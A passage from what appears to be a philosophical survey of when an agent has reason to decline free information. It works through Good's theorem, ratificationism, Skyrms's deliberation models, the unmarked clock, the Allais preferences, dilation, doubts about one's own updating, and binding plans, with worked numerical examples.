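U(not look supposing look) = Σₖ c(K given look) × V(B & K)

Exactly one lesson would be true if she looked, so the value of not looking can be divided among the lessons:

U(not look supposing look) = Σₑ c(E given look) × Σₖ c(K given look & E) × V(B & K)

Whatever she learns, the best act is then worth at least as much as B. The average of these maximum values is therefore at least the average value of B, so looking is ratifiable. This holds however she would have chosen B, and whether or not B would have been a good choice.

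The anxious patient declined because her earlier and later credences conflicted. That conflict does not arise here, because both values are calculated from the agent's credences given that she looks.

The proviso about terminal acts is essential. In Middle Knowledge, the box the agent would take without reading the note varies with the causal state, so no single act B can represent her uninformed choice. Even supposing that she reads the note, choosing without it is worth 1, while following it is worth only 0.9. Reading the note is therefore not ratifiable, and the rule forbids it.

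### Not looking is evidence too

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz assumes that looking is evidence about the causal state and that not looking is not. These assumptions conflict whenever the agent is unsure whether she will look. Her credence in a state must be the average of her credences in it given each option:

c(K) = c(look) × c(K given look) + c(not look) × c(K given not look)

If c(K given not look) equals c(K), then c(K given look) must also equal c(K), unless her credence that she will look is 0. If looking is a sign that the black-box coin is heads, then not looking must be a sign that it is tails.

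The proof above does not use the assumption about not looking, so the main result still holds. But the paper also claims that not looking can fail to be ratifiable, and its example depends on the mistake. In that example, Finkelstein is 60 percent reliable, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 that she will look and 0.5 that the black-box coin is heads. Her credence in heads is 0.6 given that she looks, so it has to be 0.4 given that she does not, but the paper leaves it at 0.5.

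With the paper's other figures, the white coin lands heads with probability 2/3 if the black one is heads and 1/4 if it is tails, and the agent will bet only after seeing heads. The corrected calculation is:

U(look supposing not look) = 0.4 × 2/3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/4 × (−2) ≈ −0.03

If she doesn't look, she won't bet, which is worth 0. Not looking is therefore ratifiable in this example. The paper's figure of 0.083 is the causal value of looking while she is undecided, so an undecided causal agent still has a reason to look.

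A small change to the example shows that the claim itself is true. If Finkelstein is only 55 percent reliable and the white coin is as informative as before, her credence in heads is 0.45 given that she does not look. At that credence, looking is worth 0.45 × 2/3 − 0.55 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.025, so not looking is not ratifiable and the rule requires her to look.

Another example in the paper is meant to show a causal agent declining free information. It makes Finkelstein 90 percent reliable but keeps 0.8 and 0.4 as the credences in heads that the agent might reach by looking. Reflection requires an average of these to equal 0.9, which is impossible because both are lower. The constructed version of the coins used earlier avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

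### What the rule permits

In that version, the agent will bet if she looks, whatever she sees, and will not bet if she doesn't look. The table gives the values of her options on each supposition, along with the values for Rain, where the predictor is almost never wrong.

| | Supposing she looks | Supposing she does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Coins: look | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Coins: do not look | 0 | 0 |
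| Rain: look | 1 | 0 |
| Rain: do not look | 0 | 2 |

All four options are ratifiable, because each is the better one supposing the agent chooses it. Principled ratificationism permits her either to look at the coin or not to look, whereas ordinary causal decision theory forbids looking while she is undecided.

The same permission is harder to defend in Rain. People who check end up with about a dollar less than people who don't, and under both theories an undecided agent should not check, yet the rule permits her to check.

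The rule needs a way to choose among ratifiable options, and with either of the obvious ways, the agent sometimes declines free information. If she picks the ratifiable option with the higher causal value, she declines to look in both cases, as an ordinary causal agent does. If she picks the one with the higher evidential value, she looks at the coin but does not check for rain. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves it to future work whether his result extends to other versions of ratificationism.

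He thinks the rule does better than causal decision theory because it takes account of what the act of looking reveals. That is a real difference, but the result shows only that an agent who has decided to look will not then wish she had decided otherwise. The causal agent who declined to look at Finkelstein's coin already knew this. It doesn't address her worry, because she would not regret looking until she had lost the bet.

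### Deliberation as a source of information

An agent can learn about her own choice just by deliberating. As she comes to favour an act, she gets evidence that she will do it, and this may also be evidence about the causal state. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms treats this evidence as another kind of free information and asks whether the agent should use it.

He thinks an evidential agent may not want self-knowledge that would lead her to take both of Newcomb's boxes. Requiring her to choose ratifiable acts can therefore conflict with maximizing evidential value.

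For a causal agent, he argues that the requirement almost follows from maximizing causal value. By Good's theorem, she should use free information, including whatever her deliberation reveals. If she does, she cannot settle on an unratifiable act, because it will look worse than some alternative as she gets close to choosing it. His argument uses the unqualified form of the theorem, so it also requires that deliberating is not itself a symptom. If a predictor had rewarded people he expected to decide at once, a causal agent could have the same reason to avoid deliberating as the bettor had to avoid the white box.

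Skyrms's proof in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* supports part of this argument. He shows that if an agent knows that she will learn something, conditionalize on it and then maximize causal value, and also knows which act she will choose after each possible lesson, then she must already be certain that she will choose an act that is now ratifiable. The landowner, for example, will drill only after a positive test, so supposing that she drills amounts to supposing that the test was positive, and drilling is her best act on that supposition. In general, an act that is best after each of several lessons is also best given only that one of them is true.

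### The demon and the two boxes

Some decisions have no ratifiable act. In Skyrms's example, the agent must choose between two opaque boxes, A and B. A mean demon has predicted the agent's choice and put money in the other box: $1,000 in A if she predicted B, or $1,100 in B if she predicted A.

Suppose the agent thinks the demon is a perfect predictor. Let p be her credence that she will take A, which is then also her credence that the money is in B:

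U(A) = (1 − p) × 1,000

U(B) = p × 1,100

The table shows what happens if she starts with no inclination toward either box and becomes certain at each step that she will take whichever box looks better.

| | p | Value of A | Value of B | Better box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 500 | 550 | B |
| Certain she will take B | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | A |
| Certain she will take A | 1 | 0 | 1,100 | B |

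After that, she alternates between the last two rows forever. The two values are equal only when 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,100 × p, which gives p = 10/21, or about 0.476. Each box is then worth about $524. If the demon were only 90 percent accurate, this value of p would fall only slightly, to about 0.470.

Reed Richter took this kind of oscillation as a sign that something is wrong with causal decision theory. Richard Sharvy and William Harper replied that the agent should be allowed to randomize, since there may be a ratifiable mixture of the two acts. Richter answered that randomizing can have a downside. In Skyrms's example, the demon will boil the agent in oil if it catches her randomizing.

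Skyrms argues that the agent has misapplied Good's theorem, which compares choosing now with making the same choice later, after learning something. If deliberation may never end, she is instead comparing choosing now with a process in which she might never choose. Taking B immediately is worth $550 by her initial credences. If she gets nothing when she fails to decide, causal decision theory can advise her to take B without deliberating further.

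### Three shells

The same trouble can arise even when a decision has a ratifiable act. In another of Skyrms's examples, the agent chooses one of three shells and receives whatever is under it. A very good predictor has arranged the money according to this table, and the agent will be shot if she tries to randomize.

| | He predicted shell 1 | He predicted shell 2 | He predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
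| Choose shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Choose shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Only shell 1 is ratifiable. If she chooses shell 2, shell 3 is better, and if she chooses shell 3, shell 2 is better.

Suppose she begins with a very small credence that she will choose shell 1 and divides the rest equally between the other two. Shell 2 is then worth about $105, shell 3 about $60 and shell 1 almost nothing. If the predictor is perfect, deliberation leads her towards a credence of about 2/3 that she will choose shell 2, at which point shells 2 and 3 are both worth about $73. She never comes close to choosing shell 1, and if she cannot decide between the other two, she gets nothing. Choosing shell 2 at the start would have had a higher causal value than deliberating.

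Skyrms also rejects the strategy of choosing the best ratifiable act, which he attributes to Harper. Here that strategy leads to shell 1 and ten cents, although before deliberating the agent expects either alternative to be worth far more.

The example also counts against principled ratificationism, which requires her to take shell 1. With a perfect predictor, everyone who follows the rule gets ten cents, while people who break it get $10 or $20. A causal theorist cannot dismiss this as a reward for irrationality, because shell 1 also has by far the lowest causal value at the start. If the rule is wrong here, its permitting a symptomatic look gives less support for looking.

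### When deliberation counts as learning

Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate a whole strategy for deliberating, not each step on its own. If free information were always available and she could always put off acting, an agent who applied Good's theorem at every step would go on learning and never act. The theorem supports a strategy only if the strategy as a whole is free, which requires that failing to decide carry no expected loss. She could arrange this with a time limit, after which a random device would choose for her with probabilities that match her inclinations at that moment, but the demon with the oil would not allow it.

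The strategy must also satisfy Reflection, which requires the agent's present estimate of each act's value to equal the average of the estimates she expects to end with. She therefore cannot choose a way of deliberating for the good news it is likely to produce. Reflection also rules out the large swings between the two boxes. An agent who thinks she may change her mind is not certain of what she will do, so whenever one box looks better, her credence should move only part of the way toward 0 or 1. Skyrms reports that simple models of this kind tend to converge on an equilibrium.

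But Reflection also limits what the agent can foresee. As Skyrms says of deliberation, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." An agent who can work out that her credence in taking A will end at 10/21 should have that credence already. She can learn something from deliberating only if she is unsure where it will lead.

In the case of the demon's boxes, the value of the better box is $550 when p is 0.5 and falls to its minimum, about $524, when p is 10/21. An agent who foresaw a move from 0.5 to 10/21 would therefore expect deliberation to leave her with a worse best option. Good's theorem doesn't support such a move, because a foreseen change in p violates Reflection, so if she ought to be at the balance point, it must be for some other reason.

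In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms considers an agent who knows that she will maximize causal value but does not know how she would break a tie. In a demon case similar to the boxes, he shows that this self-knowledge is consistent only with credences that make the two acts equally good. For the boxes, that means p must be 10/21. He does not conclude that every agent should have such credences. An agent who sees that no act is ratifiable "may as well forget about ratifiability" and choose the act with the highest value by her current credences, even if she expects to regret it.

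### Deciding from a state of balance

Arntzenius's deliberational decision theory builds on Skyrms's models. Pressing the button looks good to Johnny, so he raises his credence that he will press it, though not all the way to 1. This makes him think it more likely that he is a psychopath, so he recalculates, and he continues until he has no further reason to change his credences.

Pressing and not pressing are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, since 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0 given that he does not, so his credence that he will press must be 10/99, or about 0.10. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but pressing would still be worth 1 with those figures, so Johnny would not yet be in balance.)

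Johnny ends his deliberation with credences about what he will do, which Arntzenius tentatively calls a mixed decision. He does not hand the choice to a random device, which he may not have and which would give him a new set of options. On this view, decision theory is used to assess those credences, not to determine which act is rational, a consequence that Arntzenius admits is odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal depends on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends a similar account by Joyce.

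Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, distinguishes evaluating an act from being ready to choose it. An agent should always evaluate acts by her current credences. But she should act on the result only if those credences reflect all the evidence she has about what her acts would cause and allow her to be confident that she will do what she judges best. Someone who ranks pressing the button first only because she thinks she is unlikely to press it does not meet these conditions.

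Joyce applies this to another of Egan's cases, in which the agent can shoot a tyrant. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. A successful shot is worth 10, a miss is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Her initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But when she notices that she favours shooting, she gains evidence that she has the lesion. Her deliberation reaches equilibrium only when her credence in the lesion is one half, at which point shooting and not shooting are both worth 0.

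How likely she then thinks she is to shoot depends on which of her other credences stay fixed:

| What she holds fixed | Credences held fixed | Credence that she will shoot |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly each choice indicates the lesion | 0.75 given shooting, 0.125 given not shooting | 0.6 |
| How strongly the lesion affects people's choices | 0.7 shoot with the lesion, 0.1 without it | 0.4 |

Joyce leans towards holding the lesion's effect fixed but says he has no principled argument against the alternative. In either case, the agent may shoot or not shoot once her deliberation reaches equilibrium, since the two acts are then equally good by her credences. She will regret whichever she does. Arntzenius wanted a theory without foreseeable regret, but Joyce sees nothing wrong with regret when no act is ratifiable.

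His requirement is closer to Carnap's principle of total evidence than to Good's theorem. The agent uses what deliberation has revealed because she already has that evidence, not because she expects to benefit from using it. His requirement avoids the problem that the balance point may be where her best option is worth least, but it does not require her to gather evidence she lacks.

### Deliberating about whether to look

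These accounts also apply to the decision whether to look, but they do not restore the general advice to look. While she is undecided, Finkelstein's bettor prefers not to look, so deliberation makes her less inclined to look. Becoming less inclined makes her more confident that the black-box coin is tails up, which makes looking seem even worse.

If she had begun with a credence above about 0.71 that she would look, deliberation would instead have raised it until she was certain to look. Rain has a similar tipping point.

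In these cases, deliberation therefore strengthens whichever inclination the agent starts with, rather than oscillating as it did with the demon's boxes. An agent who starts undecided still ends up declining the free information.

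## Failures that both theories share

In every case since Newcomb's box, the agent had reason to decline free information because one of her acts was evidence about a state it did not cause. But an agent can also have reason to decline free information when none of her acts is evidence of anything. In such cases, evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice, so the cases do not favour either theory.

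### A glance at an unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow adapt an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has one hand and no marks on its face. The hand can point in any of 60 evenly spaced directions, numbered here from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at the clock can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

Before she looks, she thinks every position is equally likely. She can buy a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it is at an even number. Each bet is worth 0.5 × $1 − $0.60 = −$0.10 to her, so she should buy neither. The table shows what happens if she looks first.

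| Position of the hand | Positions left open | Credence in odd | Credence in even | Bet she buys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 51, 52, 53 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Odd | Loses 60 cents |
| 53 | 52, 53, 54 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Even | Loses 60 cents |

The same thing happens at every position, because even numbers have odd neighbours and vice versa. After she looks, the bet she buys seems worth about 7 cents, but it always loses. Before she looks, looking is worth −0.60 to her, and she would pay almost 60 cents to avoid it. Neither looking nor betting tells her anything about the hand, so −0.60 is both the evidential and the causal value of looking.

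Good's proof assumes that exactly one of the possible lessons is true. Here the lessons overlap. If the hand is at 52, for example, "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" are both true. Each position belongs to three lessons, so the probabilities of the lessons add up to 3 instead of 1. Good's formula would therefore give looking a value of 60 × 3/60 × (2/3 − 0.6) = 0.20 dollars, but she is certain to lose 0.60 dollars if she looks.

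Reflection also fails, even though the agent conditionalizes perfectly. She will later be 2/3 confident that the hand is at an odd number only if it is at an even one. Her current credence that it is at an odd number, conditional on her later having that confidence, should therefore be 0.

According to Ahmed and Salow, she can't correct for this even though she knows all this about the clock, because she can't tell which lesson she has received. The lesson "51, 52 or 53" comes only when the hand is at 52, so if she could tell that she had received it, she could work out the exact position and buy the winning bet. But for all she has learned, the hand might be at 53, and then her lesson would have been "52, 53 or 54".

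The main objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this idea is natural, but that it conflicts with the equally natural idea that a glance at an unmarked clock gives the kind of evidence they describe. They do not try to settle which is right, and they mention an alternative treatment by Cohen and Comesaña on which the clock would be consistent with Good's theorem. They argue that "look before you leap" was supposed to be obvious, and that it isn't obvious if it depends on a disputed theory of perception. This reply seems fair, but it shows only that the theorem needs a substantial assumption about evidence. It does not show that anyone has ever had a reason to look away from a clock.

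One might also ask how she can act on a credence without knowing what it is. Ahmed and Salow answer with an ancient example of a dog that comes to three paths, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally without having any beliefs about its beliefs. They also describe a clock for which the bettor knows what she will prefer. She sees the hand for slightly longer when it is at an odd number. The extra time lets her place the hand exactly, but is too short for her to notice. She will then favour odd whatever she sees, because her credence in odd will be 1 if the hand is at an odd number and 2/3 if it isn't. Buying the odd bet every time is worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.10, so she should still not look.

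The example works only if her glance is fairly blurred. If her credence after looking were 0.8 in the true position and 0.1 in each neighbour, she would buy the winning bet. Whenever her credence in each neighbour is above 1/4, there is a price at which she buys only the losing bet.

### Risk and the Allais choices

An agent with accurate perception may also not want free information if it cares about risk in a way that expected utility doesn't capture. The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and the table gives the prizes in millions of dollars.

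| | 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, since a 10 percent chance of five million seems better than an 11 percent chance of one million. But they prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because gamble 4 guarantees them a million.

Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. Gambles 3 and 4 are gambles 1 and 2 with a million added for the numbers from 12 to 100, which raises both expected utilities by the same amount. By the Independence axiom, such a shared change should not affect the choice. Both evidential and causal decision theory imply this axiom in cases like this one. Some decision theorists still think that the Allais preferences are rational, because certainty is a feature of a whole gamble and an agent may reasonably care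 about it.

Suppose that an agent with these preferences can find out, before she chooses, whether the number is 11 or below. If it is, gambles 1 and 3 both give her a 10/11 chance of five million, while gambles 2 and 4 both give her one million for certain. If she then prefers the chance of five million, she will take gamble 3 over gamble 4, and if she prefers the certain million, she will take gamble 2 over gamble 1. Either way, she goes against one of her original preferences. If the number is above 11, her choice makes no difference. Ahmed and Salow conclude that for at least one of the two choices, she will expect finding out first to do her no good and possibly some harm.

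Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives a way to calculate the harm. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of her probability of doing at least that well. Suppose her function squares the probability, and she values getting nothing at 0, one million at 1 and five million at 2 (invented figures). In gamble 3, she has a 0.99 chance of at least one million and a 0.10 chance of five million, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. The same method gives the other values.

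| | Before looking | After learning "11 or below" |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0.02 | 1.65 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.0121 | 1 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.9901 | 1.65 |
| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 |

These are the Allais preferences. If she has to choose between gambles 3 and 4, looking will lead her to take gamble 3 when the number is 11 or below. From her present point of view, that is the same as taking gamble 3 from the start, which is worth 0.9901. If she chooses without looking, she can take gamble 4, which is worth 1.

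In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that looking for more evidence is not always instrumentally rational, because the gains may not make up for the risk that the evidence is misleading. In this example, the risk is that the agent learns "11 or below", gambles, and gets nothing because the number was 1. The probability of this is only 1 percent, while the probability that looking gets her five million instead of one million is 10 percent. Looking would be better than gamble 4 on an ordinary average, but she declines because she gives extra weight to the certainty she would lose.

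Critics take this as a reason to reject such theories, since someone could charge the agent a dollar to let them choose without the information. Ahmed and Salow don't endorse the Allais preferences, but they doubt that the value of free evidence can be used as a neutral argument against them. Inconclusive evidence can move a person's credence away from the truth. Expected utility theory implies that the benefits of free evidence always outweigh this risk, but someone who rejects the theory because of how it treats risk has no reason to accept that implication.

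### Imprecise credences

Another challenge to Good's theorem comes from the view that an agent with little evidence should not have a single precise credence. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele represent such an agent's opinion by a set of credence functions. They imagine two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it. The agent can make a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

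Any surplus of black marbles in one urn is matched by a shortage in the other, so every function in her set gives black a credence of 0.5, and the bet is worth 1. If she learns which urn the coin chose, her credences in black will range from 0 to 1, an effect known as dilation, and the expected value of the bet will range from −1 to 3. If she follows the cautious rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest, she will then decline the bet and get 0. She would therefore now pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

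Good's theorem does apply to each function in her set taken alone. Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee in which Mrs. Black thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn and Mr. White thinks they are all in the second. Each would want to learn which urn it is if they could then decide alone, but they must decide together. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every function in the set ranks some alternative higher. This rule sometimes allows her to pay to avoid free evidence, but never requires her to.

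### Doubting one's own updating

Skyrms's prisoner with the worm expected to update badly. Neth shows that even a small credence that one will update badly can give free information negative value. In his example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can decline to bet on the second toss, or bet and win $1 if she is right and lose $2 if she is wrong. The first toss tells her nothing about the second, so she should not bet. But she has a small credence, ε, that seeing the first toss will make her commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 percent confident that the coin will land the other way next time. She would then make a bet that she now values at −$0.50. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her.

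Information can be unwelcome for this reason even when it is relevant. In Neth's other example, the coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks that the second toss has a 2/3 chance of matching the first. She can make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditionalizes after seeing the first toss, she will make the modest bet that the second toss will match, which is worth 1/3. If she overreacts, she will make the reckless one, which by her present credences is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2. She should decline to look if her credence that she will overreact is above 1/7. (Neth supposes that overreacting would raise her credence in a match to 0.9, but at that figure she would value both bets at 0.8. The example works if it would raise her credence to, say, 0.95.)

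Ann declines the information because she thinks she might make one of these mistakes, whether or not she ever would. Neth argues that this is reasonable, since whether she will conditionalize is an empirical question and psychologists have found that people often don't. Neth uses the same idea to explain blind grading. A teacher may hide the names on essays because she suspects that knowing a student got an A last time would influence her more than it should.

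### When someone else knows that you know

In all these cases, the agent is worried about what she will do with the information. In a game, she may also have to worry about what other people will do once they know that she has it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* presents an example from a textbook by the game theorist Martin Osborne. Rose chooses row T or B, and at the same time Colin chooses column L, M or R (the names are added here). Their payoffs depend on which of two equally likely states is actual. In each cell of the table, Rose's payoff comes first, and ε is between 0 and 1/2.

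| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: Rose plays T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| State 1: Rose plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2: Rose plays T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| State 2: Rose plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither Rose nor Colin knows the state. If Rose plays T, L gives Colin 2ε, while M and R each give him 1.5ε on average. If she plays B, L gives him 2, while M and R each give him 1.5 on average. L is therefore his best choice whatever she does. Rose can work this out, so she plays B and they get 2 each.

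Now suppose that Colin learns the state and Rose knows that he has learned it. In state 1, R is his best choice whatever she does, and in state 2, M is. Rose knows that he will no longer play L, so B would give her 0, and she plays T for a certain 1. Colin gets 3ε, which is less than 1.5. If ε is 0.1, becoming informed lowers his payoff from 2 to 0.3. (Wheeler also allows ε to be 0, but the first game then has a second equilibrium, in which Rose plays T.)

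Becoming informed causes Colin's loss, because Rose responds by playing T. In the same way, the sensor at the window changed what went into the boxes because the agent had looked. If Colin could learn the state without Rose knowing, she would still play B and he would get 3. Information that changes another player's choice is not free in Good's sense, so the game is not a counterexample to his theorem. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, Colin should decline the information.

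The two theories would disagree in a constructed variation of the game, a version of Newcomb's problem in which Rose has already chosen based on a reliable prediction of whether he will look. Looking would raise his payoff by ε if she had played T and by 1 if she had played B, so a causal agent would look. An evidential agent would decline, because he would treat looking as a sign that she had played T.

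Osborne says that a person deciding alone, unlike a player in a game, cannot be worse off with more information, because she can ignore it. Savage made the same remark about his own version of the theorem. Wheeler uses dilation to argue against this. The clock and Ann's coins also count against it, since in each case the agent expects that she won't ignore the information once she has it.

### A principle for agents who keep to their plans

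If an agent could be sure of ignoring information whenever she now thinks she should, most of these problems would disappear. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye uses this idea to build a weaker principle, the Comparative Value of Evidence for the Resolute. It implies that an agent should prefer the more informative of two experiments if both have negligible cost and she is certain that, whichever she performs, she will follow the plan that looks best to her beforehand. Deciding without gathering information counts as an experiment that yields none.

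The argument is that more information gives her more plans to choose from. If a forecast is right 90 percent of the time, someone who follows it will carry an umbrella on 90 percent of wet days and 10 percent of dry ones. Nobody can produce that pattern using a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. But someone with the better forecast can match the results of following the worse one by carrying an umbrella with probability 7/8 when the better forecast predicts rain and 1/8 when it doesn't. In general, Ye counts one experiment as more informative than another if adding random noise to its results can reproduce the other's, but not the reverse. As in Maher's result about agents who can control their later choices, the extra plans cannot hurt her as long as she keeps to the one that now looks best.

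A resolute agent with the Allais preferences can look and still take gamble 4, so she loses nothing by looking. Nor does the agent with the two urns, who can learn which urn it is and still bet. Ann can arrange for a machine to place the modest bet for her, and she gains by looking.

At the clock, a resolute bettor can look and buy nothing, but she may be able to do better. Ye considers a clock with four positions and supposes that, 80 percent of the time, the bettor correctly identifies the three positions her glance leaves open. Otherwise, she mistakes them for a set centred on a neighbouring position. She could plan to bet on odd or even according to which the middle position seems to be. This plan wins 80 percent of the time and is worth 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. But if she conditionalizes on her actual evidence, her credences will favour the opposite bet and she will be tempted to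 abandon the plan.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to adopt a rule proposed by Gallow. Ye notes that under this rule, an agent conditionalizes on the fact that she is updating on a certain piece of evidence, instead of on the evidence itself. The bettor would then be 80 percent confident of the right answer and would want to follow her plan. Unlike the original lessons, these facts about her updating form a partition, which Good's proof required.

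Ye's principle assumes that the information is free and that adding options never makes a previously unacceptable option acceptable. Most alternatives to expected utility theory satisfy the second condition. The principle also assumes that the agent is certain she will keep to her plan, though Ye takes no position on whether rationality requires her to do so. That assumption may be hard to satisfy, because if Ann has reason to doubt that she will update correctly, she probably also has reason to doubt that she will stick to a plan once her updated credences count against it.

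Ye also sets aside cases in which states depend on acts. The principle therefore doesn't imply that Colin should become informed. If he became informed, Rose would play T even if he privately intended to play L, so he would need to convince her of his plan as well as keep to it. The principle also doesn't cover the evidential agent at the clinic, who declined the test even though she expected to follow the best plan after it.

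## What the cases have in common, and what an agent should check before it looks

This table compares the main cases, using the same figures as before. Where an agent declines, the last column gives the reason.

| Case | Evidential agent | Causal agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil test | Looks | Looks | Neither looking nor drilling is evidence about the oil |
| Perfect gene test | Looks | Looks | Asking is not a symptom, and the result matters only as evidence about the gene |
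| Weak gene test, anxious patient | Looks | Declines | Asking will lead her to take a drug she now thinks is the worse choice |
| Newcomb's box | Declines | Indifferent | After looking she will take both boxes, a sign that the million is missing |
| Screening | Declines | Looks | Taking the test is a sign of illness |
| Baseball | Declines | Indifferent if she always backs the Yankees | After either announcement she will back the Red Sox, who usually lose |
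| Coins | Looks | Declines | Looking will lead her to make a bet she now thinks is bad |
| Rain | Declines | Declines | Checking is a sign of the smaller prize, and it leads her to the box she now thinks is worse |
| Note | Declines | Declines | The money is in the box she would take without reading |

The anxious patient was a causal agent. An evidential patient would ask for the weak test, because asking is a sign that she has the gene and that the drug will work. Given that she asks, taking the drug is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 to her, compared with 50 for going without it.

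### Why agents decline

An evidential agent may decline to look because the act of looking would itself be evidence of something bad. This is why she refuses the screening test and does not check for rain. A causal agent never declines for this reason alone, because she ignores what the act of looking would indicate when she decides whether to look.

Both evidential and causal agents may decline free information because of what they expect to do after getting it. In Newcomb's box and the baseball case, the evidential agent foresees an act she now regards as bad news. In the cases of the coins, the weak gene test and the weather, the causal agent foresees an act with a lower value by her present credences.

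In the note case, someone has rewarded the choice the agent would make without information. Reading the note is not bad news, and she should follow it once she has read it. She loses by reading because she gives up a choice that was certain to succeed.

Predictors also set the payoffs for the coins and in Rain, but they based them on forecasts of whether the agent would look. In such cases, an agent declines to look only because looking is bad news or because it will change her later choice for the worse.

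We can tell these reasons apart by imagining that the information arrives unrequested. The evidential patient would not mind if the clinic tested everyone, and neither agent in Rain would mind hearing the weather on the radio. The causal bettor would be glad if the white box fell open by accident. But an evidential agent would still not want to see into Newcomb's box, and neither agent would want to overhear what the note says.

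### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality. According to this principle, a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so.

The landowner, for example, can drill or not drill, and her question is whether the test is positive. She has four plans: drill either way, drill only after a positive result, drill only after a negative result, or never drill. In general, n acts and m possible answers give nᵐ plans.

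Some of these plans are constant, meaning that they prescribe the same act whatever the answer is. "Drill either way" and "never drill" are the two options she had at the start. The enlarged menu therefore contains everything on the original menu, and the best option in a finite set is at least as good as the best option in any part of it. Writing M for the original menu and M* for the enlarged one:

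max of V over M ≤ max of V over M*

The proof works for any measure V of how much she favours each option, not only expected utility. Its main assumption is that her preferences are orderly enough for such a measure to exist. Agents with the Allais preferences can meet this condition, as can agents who follow most alternatives to expected utility theory.

Conditionality also does not require her to learn anything. Ahmed and Salow describe a computer that can place a bet according to what a coin is made of, even though the bettor can't observe this and may never find out. She should still use the computer, since she can program it to make the same bet in every case.

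The possible answers do have to form a partition, but the reason is that a plan must be coherent, not that people learn that way. A plan to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive is contradictory for a Japanese car with four-wheel drive.

Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two further premises. The first is that looking gives the complete answer to some question. This is false in the case of the unmarked clock. The second is that choosing after learning the answer has the same result as choosing a plan now. This is false in the case of the Allais choices.

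Ahmed and Salow do not apply their principle to symptomatic acts, but their analysis helps with some of those cases. A look inside Newcomb's box completely settles whether it is full. The evidential agent refuses to look because, once she has looked, she will not carry out the plan she now prefers. The causal bettor refuses to look at Finkelstein's coin for the same reason.

The screening case creates a problem for Conditionality. In Ahmed and Salow's proof, an act is a function from possible worlds to payoffs. "Take the test and go untreated whatever the result" and "go untreated without a test" have the same payoff in every world, so they count as the same act. But an evidential agent values the first at −20 and the second at −5, because taking the test is a sign of illness, so her enlarged menu does not really contain her original options. For an evidential agent, Conditionality therefore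 also requires that using the mechanism is not itself a symptom.

### What a binding plan can repair

The next table shows what happens if the agent can bind herself to a plan before looking, assuming the predictors are just as accurate about people who do this.

| Case and theory | Do not look | Look, then choose | Look with a binding plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's box, evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | 990,000 |
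| Baseball, evidential | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coins, causal | 0 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Weak gene test, causal | 50 | 48 | 52.4 |
| Rain, causal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rain, evidential | about 2 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Screening, evidential | −5 | −8 | −8 |
| Note, causal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent who can bind herself to a plan before looking no longer refuses the information in the first five rows, because she was worried only about her later choice. In Newcomb's box, the baseball case and Rain, the best plan ignores what she learns, so looking does no harm but still has no value. With the coins and the gene test, the best plan uses the information, so looking makes her better off.

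A binding plan cannot help the evidential agent in the screening case or in Rain, since she objects to what the look indicates.

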